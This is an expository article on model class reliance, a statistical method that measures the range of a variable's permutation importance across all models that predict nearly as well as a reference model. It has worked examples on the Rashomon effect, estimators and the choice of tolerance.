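# Model class reliance: the range of a variable's importance across all models that predict well

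## Why the importance of a variable in one model is not enough

Model class reliance (MCR) is a method from statistics and machine learning for measuring how much accurate prediction depends on a particular variable. Most measures of a variable's importance describe a single model. MCR gives the variable's lowest and highest importance across all models that predict about as well as a chosen benchmark. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici introduced the method in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2019) because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and a variable that matters a great deal in one may hardly matter in another.

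### Models, loss and training

A model is a fixed rule that turns the values of some input variables into a prediction. An estate agent, for example, might predict the sale price of a flat from its floor area, number of rooms and distance from the city centre. A linear model multiplies each of these by a number, the variable's coefficient, and adds up the results. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to arrive at a price, such as "Is the flat larger than 60 square metres?" and "Is it within two kilometres of the centre?"

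The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. For prices, analysts often use the squared difference between the predicted and the actual price. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults, the average loss can be the share of wrong predictions. Fitting or training a model means searching for one with a low average loss on data whose outcomes are known. The analyst searches within a model class, which is a set of models chosen in advance, such as all linear models in the three variables or all decision trees with at most ten questions.

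A low loss on the training data is weak evidence that a model will predict well, because a flexible model can fit accidents of those data that will not recur. Analysts therefore hold back some observations as test data. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) recalled a 1970s project to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. The team fitted its models on the first five years of records and kept the last two for testing. The project failed because the final model gave too many false alarms.

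### Importance by shuffling

Once the estate agent has a model, they may want to know which variables it depends on. The coefficients of a linear model are not a reliable guide, because their size changes with the units (metres or kilometres, for example). Many other kinds of model have no single coefficient for each variable.

Permutation importance avoids both difficulties. The analyst first computes the model's loss on data with known outcomes. The analyst then shuffles one column, so that each flat receives the floor area of another, randomly chosen flat while the rest of the data stays unchanged, and computes the loss again without refitting the model. The column still holds the same numbers, but they no longer carry any information about the flats they are assigned to. The model relied on floor area if the loss rises sharply, and did not if the loss stays the same.

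Suppose the agent's model misses the true price by 20,000 euros on average, by 50,000 when the floor areas are shuffled, and by only 21,000 when the numbers of rooms are shuffled. Floor area is important to this model, and the number of rooms is almost irrelevant to it. But the number of rooms may still be related to the price. Large flats tend to have more rooms, so a colleague might well fit a model that uses mostly the number of rooms, misses by 20,500 euros, and gives the opposite ranking under the same test.

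Something similar happened when Breiman analysed a medical data set with 19 variables on 155 hepatitis patients and a record of who survived. He fitted a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the prediction, each grown with some randomness. When he shuffled each column in turn, variables 12 and 17 stood out as important. Yet a forest fitted on either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and a forest fitted on both did no better. The two variables were highly correlated, and either could replace the other.

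This helped explain an earlier result from the same data. An analyst had selected four variables as important, including number 12. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron then drew 500 new samples from the data and repeated a similar selection on each. None of the four was selected in more than 60% of the samples, and they concluded that nobody should take the original selection too seriously. Breiman's explanation was instead that when a model included one of the two interchangeable variables, the other tended to be left out, so each looked unreliable even though the information they shared was the most useful in the data.

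### The Rashomon effect

Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the general phenomenon that a model class often contains many different models with about the same, nearly minimal error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give very different accounts of the same violent incident. Breiman did not claim to have discovered the effect, and quoted a 1989 textbook in which Peter McCullagh and John Nelder urged statisticians to accept that data often support several models almost equally.

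Leo Breiman gave the example of a linear model that may use only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting models have an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such models. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is over twenty times as large in one as in the other. A reader would therefore draw a different conclusion about which variables matter from each model.

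Decision trees and neural networks, like linear models, can fit the same data about equally well in different ways. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3% of the training data and regrew a decision tree, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network (a model built from layers of simple connected units) 100 times on the same three-variable data, changing only the random starting values. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

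*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that uses permutation importance throughout. The data are credit histories that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition, with 23 variables and a record of who defaulted on a loan. Four of the models fitted to them are below. Boosted trees are decision trees added one after another to correct earlier errors. A support vector machine draws a boundary, curved in this case, between the two outcomes. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability. The additive risk model combines several small scores into a final one.

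| Model | Test accuracy | Rise in loss after shuffling an external risk score | Rise after shuffling recent credit inquiries | Rise after shuffling the share of the credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

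The models' accuracies span 1.5 points, and each model's accuracy varied by about two points across ten test portions of the data, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one model to another. But the share of the credit limit in use dominates the logistic regression and has no measurable importance in the additive risk model. A lender that explained its decisions by naming the most important variable would therefore give a different explanation depending on which model it used.

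### Where so many good models come from

One reason many models seem to predict equally well is that data are limited. With few observations, chance differences between samples can hide real differences in accuracy. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, argues that this source of multiplicity shrinks as the sample grows and vanishes with unlimited data. This holds if the aim is to identify the single best model. But if an analyst accepts every model within a fixed margin of the best, the slightly worse ones remain acceptable however large the sample.

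When variables are redundant, models that predict about equally well can rely on different ones, and more data of the same kind will not change this. Parikh gives an example with two predictors that have a correlation of about 0.99. A model can use mainly one, mainly the other or almost any mixture, and the error barely changes. Floor area and number of rooms are a milder case, as are the two hepatitis variables.

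Noise, meaning variation in the outcome that the inputs cannot account for, can increase the fraction of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova and colleagues (2023) explain this partly through the analyst's decisions. Noise makes the loss vary more from sample to sample, so results on the training data become a poorer guide to results on new data. The analyst notices the gap and switches to a simpler model class, where the fraction is larger. For ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large coefficients, they also proved directly that adding noise to the input variables increases this fraction.

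If noise is a main reason that many models predict well, problems with little noise should have fewer such models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, thinks this may be so, and contrasts noisy problems, such as forecasting ozone or traffic breakdowns, with image recognition, where a picture of a chair always contains a chair. But flexible model classes can produce many good models even without noise. The loss of a neural network, as a function of its internal settings, has many separate low points, and Parikh notes that training runs from different starting values typically end at different low points with similar loss. The loss would still have more than one low point however much data were used.

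The number of good models is also a poor guide to how much they disagree. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 neural networks and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting values, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Varying the starting values often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy than varying either of the others. Yet on tabular data sets, those networks generally agreed least about which variables mattered most. The experiment compared explanations of individual predictions, not permutation importance over a whole data set, so the result does not carry over directly. Still, it suggests that counting good models cannot replace measuring how much they differ in their reliance on the variable of interest.

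### Two analysts and one range

Breiman suggested combining many competing models into one. He cited a study of toxic chemicals in which researchers fitted logistic regressions to many resampled versions of the data, using four of 15 variables in each, and pooled the predictions. The pooled model was more stable than a single four-variable model and more accurate on test data. Breiman called this "one possible fix" and added that the problem still needed serious attention.

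Combining the models often works for prediction, but it leaves a variable's importance ambiguous because, as Fisher and colleagues object, many different combined models may also fit well. Suppose one model predicts the flats' prices from floor area and another from the number of rooms, and the two are equally accurate and nearly always agree. An equal mixture of their predictions is about as accurate as either model, and so is a mixture that gives the floor-area model nine-tenths of the weight. The equal mixture depends on both variables and the other almost entirely on floor area, so accuracy gives no reason to interpret one rather than the other.

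Fisher and colleagues therefore ask how well one analyst can recover the conclusions of another. Suppose two analysts receive the loan records. One fits boosted trees and reports that the external risk score matters most, while the other fits a logistic regression and reports that the share of credit in use matters most. Each report is true of the model it describes, but a reader would be wrong to take either as a finding about loan default. Trying a few more methods, as in the table, would reveal some of the disagreement but might miss the models that rely on a variable most or least.

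Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest importance a variable has among all models in a class that predict well. The analyst chooses the class, a reference model as the benchmark for good prediction, and how much additional loss to tolerate. If even the highest importance is small, no good model in the class depends much on the variable, and leaving it out adds little loss. If even the lowest is large, every good model in the class depends on it. A wide range means that the variable's importance depends on which good model the analyst chooses. Two analysts who agree on the class, the reference model and the tolerance should get the same range on the same data, even if they prefer different fitting methods.

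Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici posted a first version of the paper in January 2018 and submitted it to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that November. The journal published the revised paper, 81 pages with its proofs, in December 2019. At that time, Fisher worked at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, Rudin in computer science at Duke University and Dominici in biostatistics at Harvard.

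## How much one model relies on a variable

Shuffling a variable's column and recomputing the loss gives a rough idea of how much a model relies on that variable. Finding the lowest and highest reliance among many models requires an exact definition of reliance and a way to estimate it from a sample with an error of known size.

### Switched loss and model reliance

A model's ordinary loss is its average loss on unaltered observations. The population version averages over the distribution the data come from, and the empirical version averages over the sample.

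The switched loss is based on pairs of flats drawn independently at random. The model predicts the second flat's price from the first flat's floor area and the second flat's other variables, and the switched loss is its expected loss over all such pairs. As after a shuffle, the floor areas keep their usual distribution but are uninformative about the price.

Fisher and colleagues define model reliance (MR) as the ratio of the two:

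MR = switched loss ÷ ordinary loss

A value of 2 means that the loss doubles when the variable becomes uninformative, and a value of 1 means that the loss does not change. The estate agent's model misses by 20,000 euros on average, and its reliance is 2.5 on floor area (50,000 ÷ 20,000) and 1.05 on the number of rooms (21,000 ÷ 20,000). The "variable" can also be a group, such as floor area and number of rooms, whose values then move together from one observation to another.

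MR compares losses, so it does not reflect changes in the predictions that leave the average loss the same. A model can use a variable and still have a reliance of 1 if using it neither raises nor lowers the average loss.

### A running example

Two artificial data sets, A and B, make it possible to work out reliance by hand. In both, the variables X1 and X2 have mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is

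Y = 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 + noise

The noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of both variables. The correlation between X1 and X2 is 0 in data set A and 0.9 in data set B. The loss is squared error.

The best possible model predicts 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2. Its only error is the noise, so its ordinary loss is 1 in both data sets. The switched loss replaces X1 with X1′, the value from another observation, which makes the error 0.5·(X1 − X1′) + noise. X1 and X1′ are independent and each has variance 1, so their difference has variance 2. Multiplying the difference by 0.5 reduces its variance to 0.5, and the noise adds 1. The switched loss is therefore 1.5, and dividing it by the ordinary loss gives a reliance on X1 of 1.5 in both A and B.

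This holds even for B, where X2 carries most of the information in X1, because the model is a fixed formula and does not give X2 more weight when the values of X1 become wrong.

### Models with a reliance below 1

Some models predict better after the shuffle. In data set A, the model −0.2·X1 + 0.5·X2 has the wrong sign for X1. Its ordinary loss is 1.49. With switched values the loss falls to 1.29, because the wrong sign does less harm when applied to random values of X1 than to the correct ones. The reliance is therefore about 0.87. Dropping X1 gives a model with a reliance of exactly 1 and a lower ordinary loss of 1.25.

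Fisher and colleagues show that such a rival exists under fairly general conditions. Suppose a list of numbers, such as coefficients, describes each model in the class, and the best model has a reliance above 1. If reliance varies continuously as the numbers change gradually from those of the below-1 model to those of the best model, it must equal 1 at some point. If the loss is also a convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) function of the numbers, the loss at that point can't exceed the loss at the worse end of the path, which is the below-1 model, so the model with a reliance of 1 predicts at least as well as the below-1 model.

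The argument does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Where it applies, any set of good models that includes one with a reliance below 1 also includes one with a reliance of exactly 1. For most purposes, it is then enough to know that some good model does not rely on the variable, without knowing how far below 1 the reliance of other models falls.

### Estimating the switched loss from a sample

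Suppose the estate agent has data on only three flats, and a model that multiplies the floor area by 5,000 euros per square metre. The table gives the model's error for each flat, in thousands of euros, with each of the three floor areas as input.

| Flat | With 40 m² | With 60 m² | With 80 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (40 m², price 250) | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Second (60 m², price 270) | 70 | 30 | 130 |
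| Third (80 m², price 380) | 180 | 80 | 20 |

The three errors on the diagonal, where each flat has its own floor area, average 33.3, which is the empirical ordinary loss. Fisher and colleagues' main estimator of the switched loss is the average of all the other entries, which is 110 here. Dividing this by the ordinary loss gives a reliance of 3.3. With n observations, there are n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries.

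The older method, which Breiman used in *Random Forests* (2001), relies on a single random shuffle. Each tree in a random forest learns from a random part of the data. For each tree, Breiman shuffled a variable's values among the observations that the tree had not used, then ran those observations through the tree. He collected the votes of all the trees and reported the percentage increase in the error rate. An increase of 50% corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. Fisher and colleagues instead switch the inputs of the whole finished model, so their measure applies to any kind of model.

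The estimate from a single shuffle depends on which shuffle is drawn. The three floor areas can be arranged in six ways, with average errors of 33.3, 46.7, 86.7, 100, 120 and 120, so the estimated reliance can range from 1 to 3.6. The six errors average 84.4, well below 110, because some shuffles leave a flat with its own floor area. A random shuffle leaves one observation in place on average, however many observations there are.

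Averaging over every possible shuffle would remove the effect of chance, but 20 observations can be shuffled in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Across all shuffles of n observations, each pairing of one observation with another's value occurs equally often, (n − 1)! times. Averaging over the n(n − 1) pairings once each therefore gives the same result as averaging over all shuffles and leaving out the cases where an observation keeps its own value. For 20 observations, that takes 380 evaluations.

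Ordinary shuffles do include such cases. To correct for them, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, multiply the average rise in loss over all shuffles by n/(n − 1). In the example, the rise is 84.4 − 33.3 = 51.1, and multiplying by 3/2 gives 76.7, which equals 110 − 33.3. With 1,000 observations the correction is only 0.1%, and random variation between shuffles is usually the larger problem. Analysts reduce that variation by averaging several shuffles, which *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) describes as an approximation to the average over all n! arrangements.

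When n is large, even n(n − 1) evaluations can be too many. Fisher and colleagues offer an estimator that needs fewer. It splits the sample into halves and swaps the variable's values between the first observation in each half, then the second in each half, and so on. This is one shuffle in which no observation keeps its own value. With 10,000 observations, it takes 10,000 evaluations instead of almost 100 million. The estimate is still right on average, but it generally varies more from sample to sample because it uses only a small share of the possible pairs.

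### What U-statistics contribute

The average over all pairs is a U-statistic, a type of estimator that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding described under that name in 1948. A U-statistic applies the same function to every group of a fixed number of observations and averages the results. The sample mean is the simplest case, with groups of one. The usual sample variance is also a U-statistic, because it equals the average, over all pairs, of half the squared difference between the two values. For the switched loss, the function takes two observations, swaps their values of X1 and averages the two resulting losses.

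The "U" stands for unbiased. Any two different observations in the sample are independent draws from the population, as in the definition of the switched loss, so the expected loss for each pair equals the population value. The average over all such pairs has the same expectation. Pairing an observation with itself would bias the average, so the diagonal of the table is left out.

Under Hoeffding's theory, the estimate is also approximately normally distributed in large samples, and for bounded losses the probability of a large error is limited at any sample size. The n(n − 1) pairs are not independent pieces of evidence, because each observation appears in many of them. As Fumagalli and colleagues note, the variance of the estimated rise in loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many observations.

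The estimates of the ordinary and switched losses are unbiased, but their ratio is generally biased, though the bias becomes small in large samples. The theory assumes that the model was chosen in advance, for example by training it on other data. For models trained on the same data, Fisher and colleagues use error bounds that hold for every model in the class at once.

Random forests need a further extension because their usual importance measure averages over many trees, each fitted to part of the sample, and each shuffle adds more randomness. *A Central Limit Theorem for the permutation importance measure* (2024) uses generalised U-statistics to prove that this measure is also approximately normal in large samples.

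### Ratio or difference

Reliance could also be defined as the switched loss minus the ordinary loss, and several earlier measures take this form. Fisher and colleagues chose the ratio because it does not depend on the scale of the outcome. If the estate agent records prices in thousands of euros instead of euros, the squared losses and the difference between them both shrink by a factor of a million, but the ratio stays the same.

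A ratio is also easy to interpret. In *Prospective prediction of first onset of major depressive disorder in midlife*, shuffling people's neuroticism scores multiplied a logistic regression's classification error by about 1.125 (the median of 100 shuffles). At that ratio, an error rate of 16% would become 18%.

The ratio becomes unstable when the ordinary loss is close to zero. Suppose a classifier gets 2 of 200 test cases wrong before the shuffle and 6 after it, so its reliance is 3. One more mistake before the shuffle would have made the ratio 2, and one fewer would have made it 6. The difference between the two error rates is 2 percentage points, and the same changes would have moved it only to 1.5 or 2.5. The difference is therefore the safer measure for very accurate models. Its statistical theory is also simpler, because the difference between two U-statistics is again unbiased. Dividing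 the difference by the variance of the outcome removes the units without dividing by a tiny loss.

### The formula for linear models

For a linear model with squared error, model reliance has an explicit formula. Write b1 and b2 for the coefficients of X1 and X2. The covariance of two variables, Cov, is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when they tend to rise together. Fisher and colleagues prove that

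MR = 1 + 2·b1·[Cov(X1, Y) − b2·Cov(X1, X2)] ÷ ordinary loss

The formula comes from multiplying out the squared error. Switching X1 makes it independent of Y and X2, which changes only the terms that multiply X1 by Y or by X2. The other terms stay the same because they involve either X1 alone, whose distribution is unchanged, or only Y and X2. The expression in square brackets is the covariance of X1 with what remains of Y after subtracting the model's X2 term. If b1 has the opposite sign to this covariance, reliance is below 1.

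In data set A, Cov(X1, Y) is 0.5 and Cov(X1, X2) is 0, so the best model has MR = 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. In data set B, Cov(X1, Y) is 0.95, because X1 is also related to Y through X2. But the formula subtracts 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which leaves 0.5 in the brackets, so MR is again 1.5.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, studied the difference measure for the true model. They found that, in the linear case with normally distributed variables, it equals twice the squared coefficient times the variable's variance. In the running example that is 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, which agrees with the result above. They also report that importance falls as two variables become more correlated. This happens because they hold each variable's correlation with Y constant, not its coefficient. If each variable's correlation with Y is 0.5 and Y has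 variance 1, both coefficients are 0.5 when X1 and X2 are uncorrelated, but only about 0.26 when their correlation is 0.9, so the importance of each falls from 0.5 to about 0.14. Gregorutti and colleagues attribute the fall to the other variable still carrying similar information after the shuffle. The running example suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because the same correlation has no effect when the coefficients are unchanged.

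The linear case is also fast to compute. The estimator needs the sum of X1 times Y over all n(n − 1) pairs of different observations. This sum equals the total of X1 times the total of Y, minus the sum of the n products within single observations. The same shortcut works for X1 and X2, so the computing time grows in proportion to n rather than n². The result extends to additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable, because shuffling X1 has the same effect as shuffling the values of its curve.

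### Refitting without the variable

A common alternative is to fit a model with all the variables, fit another without X1 and compare their losses. Fisher and colleagues call this algorithm reliance, because the fitting algorithm is what the two models have in common. It gives quite different results in the running example:

| | Data set A | Data set B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X1 and X2 | 0 | 0.9 |
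| Ordinary loss of the best model | 1 | 1 |
| Its switched loss for X1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best model without X1 | 0.5·X2 | 0.95·X2 |
| Loss of the model without X1 | 1.25 | 1.0475 |

Removing X1 and refitting the model raises the loss by 25% in A and by less than 5% in B, where the refitted model recovers most of X1's contribution by giving X2 almost twice the weight. Shuffling X1 raises the loss by 50% in both. This is twice the rise from removal even in A, where X2 cannot replace X1, because shuffling removes X1's contribution and also adds a wrong value in its place.

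The two interchangeable hepatitis variables show the same contrast in real data, as do two variables in a diabetes data set that Breiman analysed. The diabetes variables ranked first and second in importance by shuffling, but adding the second to a random forest that used only the first lowered the error from 29.7% to just 29.4%.

Algorithm reliance is useful for deciding whether to collect a variable. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, mentions a new biomarker that might come to be measured routinely, and suggests both refitting and permutation importance for judging predictors. Refitting tests more directly whether the biomarker is worth measuring, since doctors who didn't have it would use a model built without it.

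Algorithm reliance compares the losses of two models, one fitted with the variable and one without it, but it does not measure how much either model relies on the variable. Fisher and colleagues illustrate this with simulated points from two groups, one clustered around a centre and the other spread around a ring. Their reference model, which used both coordinates, had a reliance of 3.47 on the first coordinate. The model refitted without that coordinate had a reliance of 1, the value for any variable a model ignores. Neither value can be recovered by comparing the two models' losses.

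In data set B, the refitted model 0.95·X2 is also a reasonable choice, because its loss is less than 5% above the lowest possible. Its reliance on X1 is 1, while the best model's is 1.5. An analyst who accepts a 5% higher loss has no reason to report only one of these numbers.

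## From one model to the range over all good models

The best model for data set B has a reliance of 1.5 on X1, and a model that ignores X1 predicts almost as well. Other models with a similar loss may rely on X1 more than the best model does. To find out how much more, we need to define exactly which models count as good.

### The Rashomon set and its two extremes

The analyst first fixes a model class, a reference model and a tolerance ε of zero or more. Fisher and colleagues define the Rashomon set R(ε) as all models f in the class that satisfy

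ordinary loss of f ≤ ordinary loss of the reference model + ε

Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest reliance in this set:

MCR−(ε) = lowest MR(f) over all f in R(ε)

MCR+(ε) = highest MR(f) over all f in R(ε)

These are population quantities. The empirical version uses sample averages both to decide which models are good enough and to compute their reliance, so it can differ from the population version because of sampling error.

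Whether a model belongs to the set depends only on its ordinary loss. A model that predicts well on unaltered data but terribly after the variable is switched therefore still belongs, and the variable's importance in that model may well be the upper end of the range.

Fisher and colleagues think of the set as the models different analysts might arrive at. Analysts may measure or filter the data differently, select different variables or write the model in a different form, and still end up with a similar loss.

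### The ranges in the running example

For data sets A and B, let the class be all linear models b1·X1 + b2·X2. The reference is the best of these models, which has a loss of 1, and the tolerance is 0.1, so a model is good if its loss is at most 1.1. Because the loss is a squared error, a good model's typical error can be only about 5% larger than the reference's.

Write d1 and d2 for the amounts by which b1 and b2 differ from the best value, 0.5, and ρ for the correlation between X1 and X2. Multiplying out the squared error gives

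loss = 1 + d1² + d2² + 2ρ·d1·d2

In data set A, ρ is 0, so a model is good if d1² + d2² is at most 0.1. On a plot of b1 against b2, these models fill a circle around the best model with a radius of √0.1, or about 0.32. In data set B, ρ is 0.9 and the circle becomes a narrow ellipse. The ellipse extends 1 from the centre in the direction where one coefficient rises as much as the other falls, but only 0.23 in the direction where both rise equally. It is long in the first direction because X1 and X2 are nearly the same, so moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the predictions. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2020) shows that good linear models fill an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, whenever the loss is squared error.

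The formula for the reliance of a linear model becomes

MR = 1 + 2·b1·(0.5 − ρ·d2) ÷ loss

In data set A this is 1 + b1 ÷ loss. The largest b1 in the circle is 0.816 and the smallest is 0.184. Both lie on the edge, where the loss is 1.1, so the ends of the range are 1 + 0.816 ÷ 1.1 = 1.74 and 1 + 0.184 ÷ 1.1 = 1.17. (Models inside the circle have a lower loss, but their b1 is closer to 0.5, which affects the ratio more.) Dong and Rudin derive a formula for uncorrelated variables, which gives a difference between switched and ordinary loss of 0.5 ± 0.316 in this example. Dividing by 1.1 and adding 1 gives the same two ends.

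In data set B the highest reliance is almost exactly at one tip of the ellipse, where b1 is about 1.21 and b2 about −0.21. There d2 is −0.707, so

MR = 1 + 2 × 1.207 × (0.5 + 0.636) ÷ 1.1 = 3.49

This model gives X1 too much weight and offsets part of the excess with X2, which works as long as the two variables are correlated. Switching X1 breaks that correlation, and the loss more than triples.

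The lowest reliance in B is 0.97, for a model with b1 at about −0.11 and b2 at about 0.88. The set also contains the model 0.95·X2, which has a loss of 1.0475 and a reliance of exactly 1. The lower end can therefore be read as 1, meaning that some good model does not use X1.

The ranges are therefore about 1.17 to 1.74 in A and 1 to 3.49 in B, although the best model has a reliance of 1.5 in both. In A, dropping X1 raises the loss by at least 0.25, which is more than the tolerance, so every good model must use it.

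### Choosing the class

If the reference model and the tolerance stay the same, enlarging the class can only widen the range and shrinking it can only narrow the range, because good models are only added in the first case and only removed in the second. Suppose the analyst knows that neither variable can lower the outcome and allows only coefficients of zero or more. The range for A does not change, because all its good models already have positive coefficients. For B, the upper end falls from 3.49 to 3.04. The model that had the highest reliance is excluded because it offset some of the weight on X1 with a negative coefficient on X2, and the model 1.18·X1 now has the highest reliance.

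The class can include more than one kind of model. Fisher and colleagues give the example of all linear models and all decision trees with fewer than six splits. But the range covers only models in the class. Even if every linear model that predicts well depends little on the variable, a neural network that predicts as well could still depend heavily on it.

A larger class may also contain a model that predicts better than the best model in the smaller class. If the analyst then adopts that model as the reference, the benchmark becomes stricter and some models that used to count as good no longer do, so the range can widen or narrow.

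### Choosing the reference model

The reference model may be a rule already in use. Fisher and colleagues mention a flowchart that a hospital emergency room uses to predict how severe an injury is. The range then describes the models that could replace the flowchart with little or no loss of accuracy.

The natural alternative is the model in the class that predicts best in the population, but nobody knows which one that is. If we used the model with the lowest loss in the sample instead, its loss there would tend to understate its loss in the population, and a new sample would produce a different benchmark. Fisher and colleagues' theory assumes a reference model fixed in advance, so they split the data, train the reference model on one part and compute the range on the other.

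The range may be wider than the analyst intended if the reference model comes from the class but is not quite the best in it. If the reference in data set A had a loss of 1.05 instead of 1, the same tolerance would allow models with a loss of up to 1.15, and the range would grow from [1.17, 1.74] to [1.10, 1.77]. As Fisher and colleagues point out, the resulting set always includes every model that would have qualified with the best model as the reference.

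### Choosing the tolerance

Fisher and colleagues set the tolerance by adding a fixed amount to the reference model's loss, while Dong and Rudin multiply the best model's loss by 1 + ε. The two methods agree if the fixed amount equals ε times the benchmark loss. In the running example, the best loss is 1, so adding 0.1 is the same as adding 10%. Fisher and colleagues also describe an absolute version, which accepts every model below a set loss, whatever the reference model's loss. This suits an analyst who knows what accuracy the task requires. The cut-off can be so strict that no model meets it, so Fisher and colleagues always include the reference model in the set.

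Decision trees can be counted, so a set of good trees can also be limited by number. The search algorithm in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) accepts either a multiplier on the best tree's score or a maximum number of trees. A maximum number keeps the computation manageable, but the gap in score between the best tree and the last one accepted then depends on how many good trees the data support.

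The table shows how the tolerance changes the ranges in the running example. Lower ends below 1 appear as 1.

| Tolerance | Range for X1 in data set A | Range for X1 in data set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.40 to 1.59 | 1.16 to 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.26 to 1.69 | 1.00 to 2.81 |
| 0.10 | 1.17 to 1.74 | 1.00 to 3.49 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 to 1.80 | 1.00 to 4.90 |

Even a tolerance of 1% produces a clear range, because the loss is almost flat near the best model and the coefficients can move a fair distance before it rises noticeably. In data set A they can move by the square root of the tolerance, which is 0.1 for a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.5 for a tolerance of 0.25. The table also shows that whether every good model needs X1 can depend on the tolerance. In data set B, every good model needs X1 at 1%, but some do without it at 5%. The change comes at 4.75%, which is the excess loss of the best model without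 X1.

Fisher and colleagues use a tolerance of 10% throughout. In two analyses they take 10% of a loss estimated on the training data, and in a simulation 10% of the variance of the noise. The figure is a convention that the theory does not require. Dong and Rudin illustrate their method with 5%. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, say the choice depends on the application. They fine-tune language models many times and keep those whose error rate is within 0.03 of the best model's. The experiments in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) use tolerances from 0.001 to 0.02.

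These numbers are not directly comparable. Three extra errors per 100 cases are a 10% increase for a classifier that gets 30 wrong, but a 60% increase for one that gets 5 wrong.

*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) recommends choosing the tolerance from data. In active learning, a committee of good models helps decide which observations to label next. The analyst fits models on half of the training data and finds the tolerance that gives them the highest average accuracy on the other half. This tolerance was 0.016 in one experiment, and the paper advises using a slightly larger value than the one found. The rule makes sense for a committee, where poor members obscure the useful disagreement. It is less suitable for model class reliance, where a single acceptable model that ignores the variable shows that good prediction does not require it, whatever the average accuracy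 of the other models.

Classical statistics has another rule for setting the tolerance. If the loss comes from a correct probability model of the data and the reference is the model that fits the sample best, Fisher and colleagues show that a tolerance of about 1.92 ÷ n, where n is the number of observations, turns the range of a coefficient into an ordinary 95% confidence interval, called a profile likelihood interval. If the noise in the running example is normal with variance 1, this tolerance equals 3.84 ÷ n in squared error, or roughly 0.004 for 1,000 observations. It shrinks towards zero as data accumulate because the interval is meant to locate one true model. A tolerance of 0.1 stays the same at any sample size because it expresses how much accuracy the analyst would give up.

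The most defensible tolerance is one the analyst can justify by how the model will be used, such as the extra error a lender would accept in exchange for a simpler rule. If no such figure exists, showing the range for several tolerances is safer. Fisher and colleagues do this in their main application by plotting the limits of reliance against the loss.

### A classification example

Fisher and colleagues made all three choices in a small simulation, the one with a central cluster and a ring. They drew 300 points for training and 300 for testing. Points in the cluster scatter around the origin with a standard deviation of one third in each direction. Points in the ring have the same scatter, but each around a random position on a circle of radius 1. The task is to predict a point's group from its two coordinates.

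Each model in the class is a cubic polynomial in the two coordinates, and its sign gives the predicted group. To limit the polynomials' flexibility, Fisher and colleagues capped the sum of the squared coefficients (apart from the constant). They chose the cap by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest. They used the hinge loss, which is zero when the polynomial has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

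The reference model is the polynomial with the lowest hinge loss on the training points, and the tolerance is 10% of the cross-validated loss. On the test points, the reference model's reliance on the first coordinate is 3.47. Fisher and colleagues used the same points to search for the good models with the lowest and highest reliance. Both models have an oval boundary around the central cluster, and the reliance of the 15 other good models in the plot falls between theirs, apart from a small approximation error.

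The model refitted without the first coordinate has a reliance of 1, but this is not necessarily the lower end of the range, because the model counts only if its loss is within the tolerance. Its loss may be too high, since with only the second coordinate it can separate the plane only along horizontal lines, and the parts of the ring to the left and right of the centre are at the same height as the cluster. The simulation uses a single sample and is meant to build intuition, so it is not evidence of how wide such ranges are in practice.

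### How to read a range

If the lower end of the range is well above 1, Fisher and colleagues advise giving the variable careful attention during modelling, because every good model relies on it. If the upper end is close to 1, the analyst can discard the variable, whichever model they choose later. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) and *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) interpret the two ends the same way for other model classes.

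Dong and Rudin give an example with real data. A survey asked drivers whether they would accept a coupon for a coffee shop in various situations. For logistic regressions that predict the answer almost as well as the best one, they report these ranges, among others:

| Variable | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Driver never drinks coffee | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Driver has no urgent destination | 1.06 | 1.16 |
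| Coffee shop is on the way | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Coupon expires within a day | 1.00 | 1.06 |
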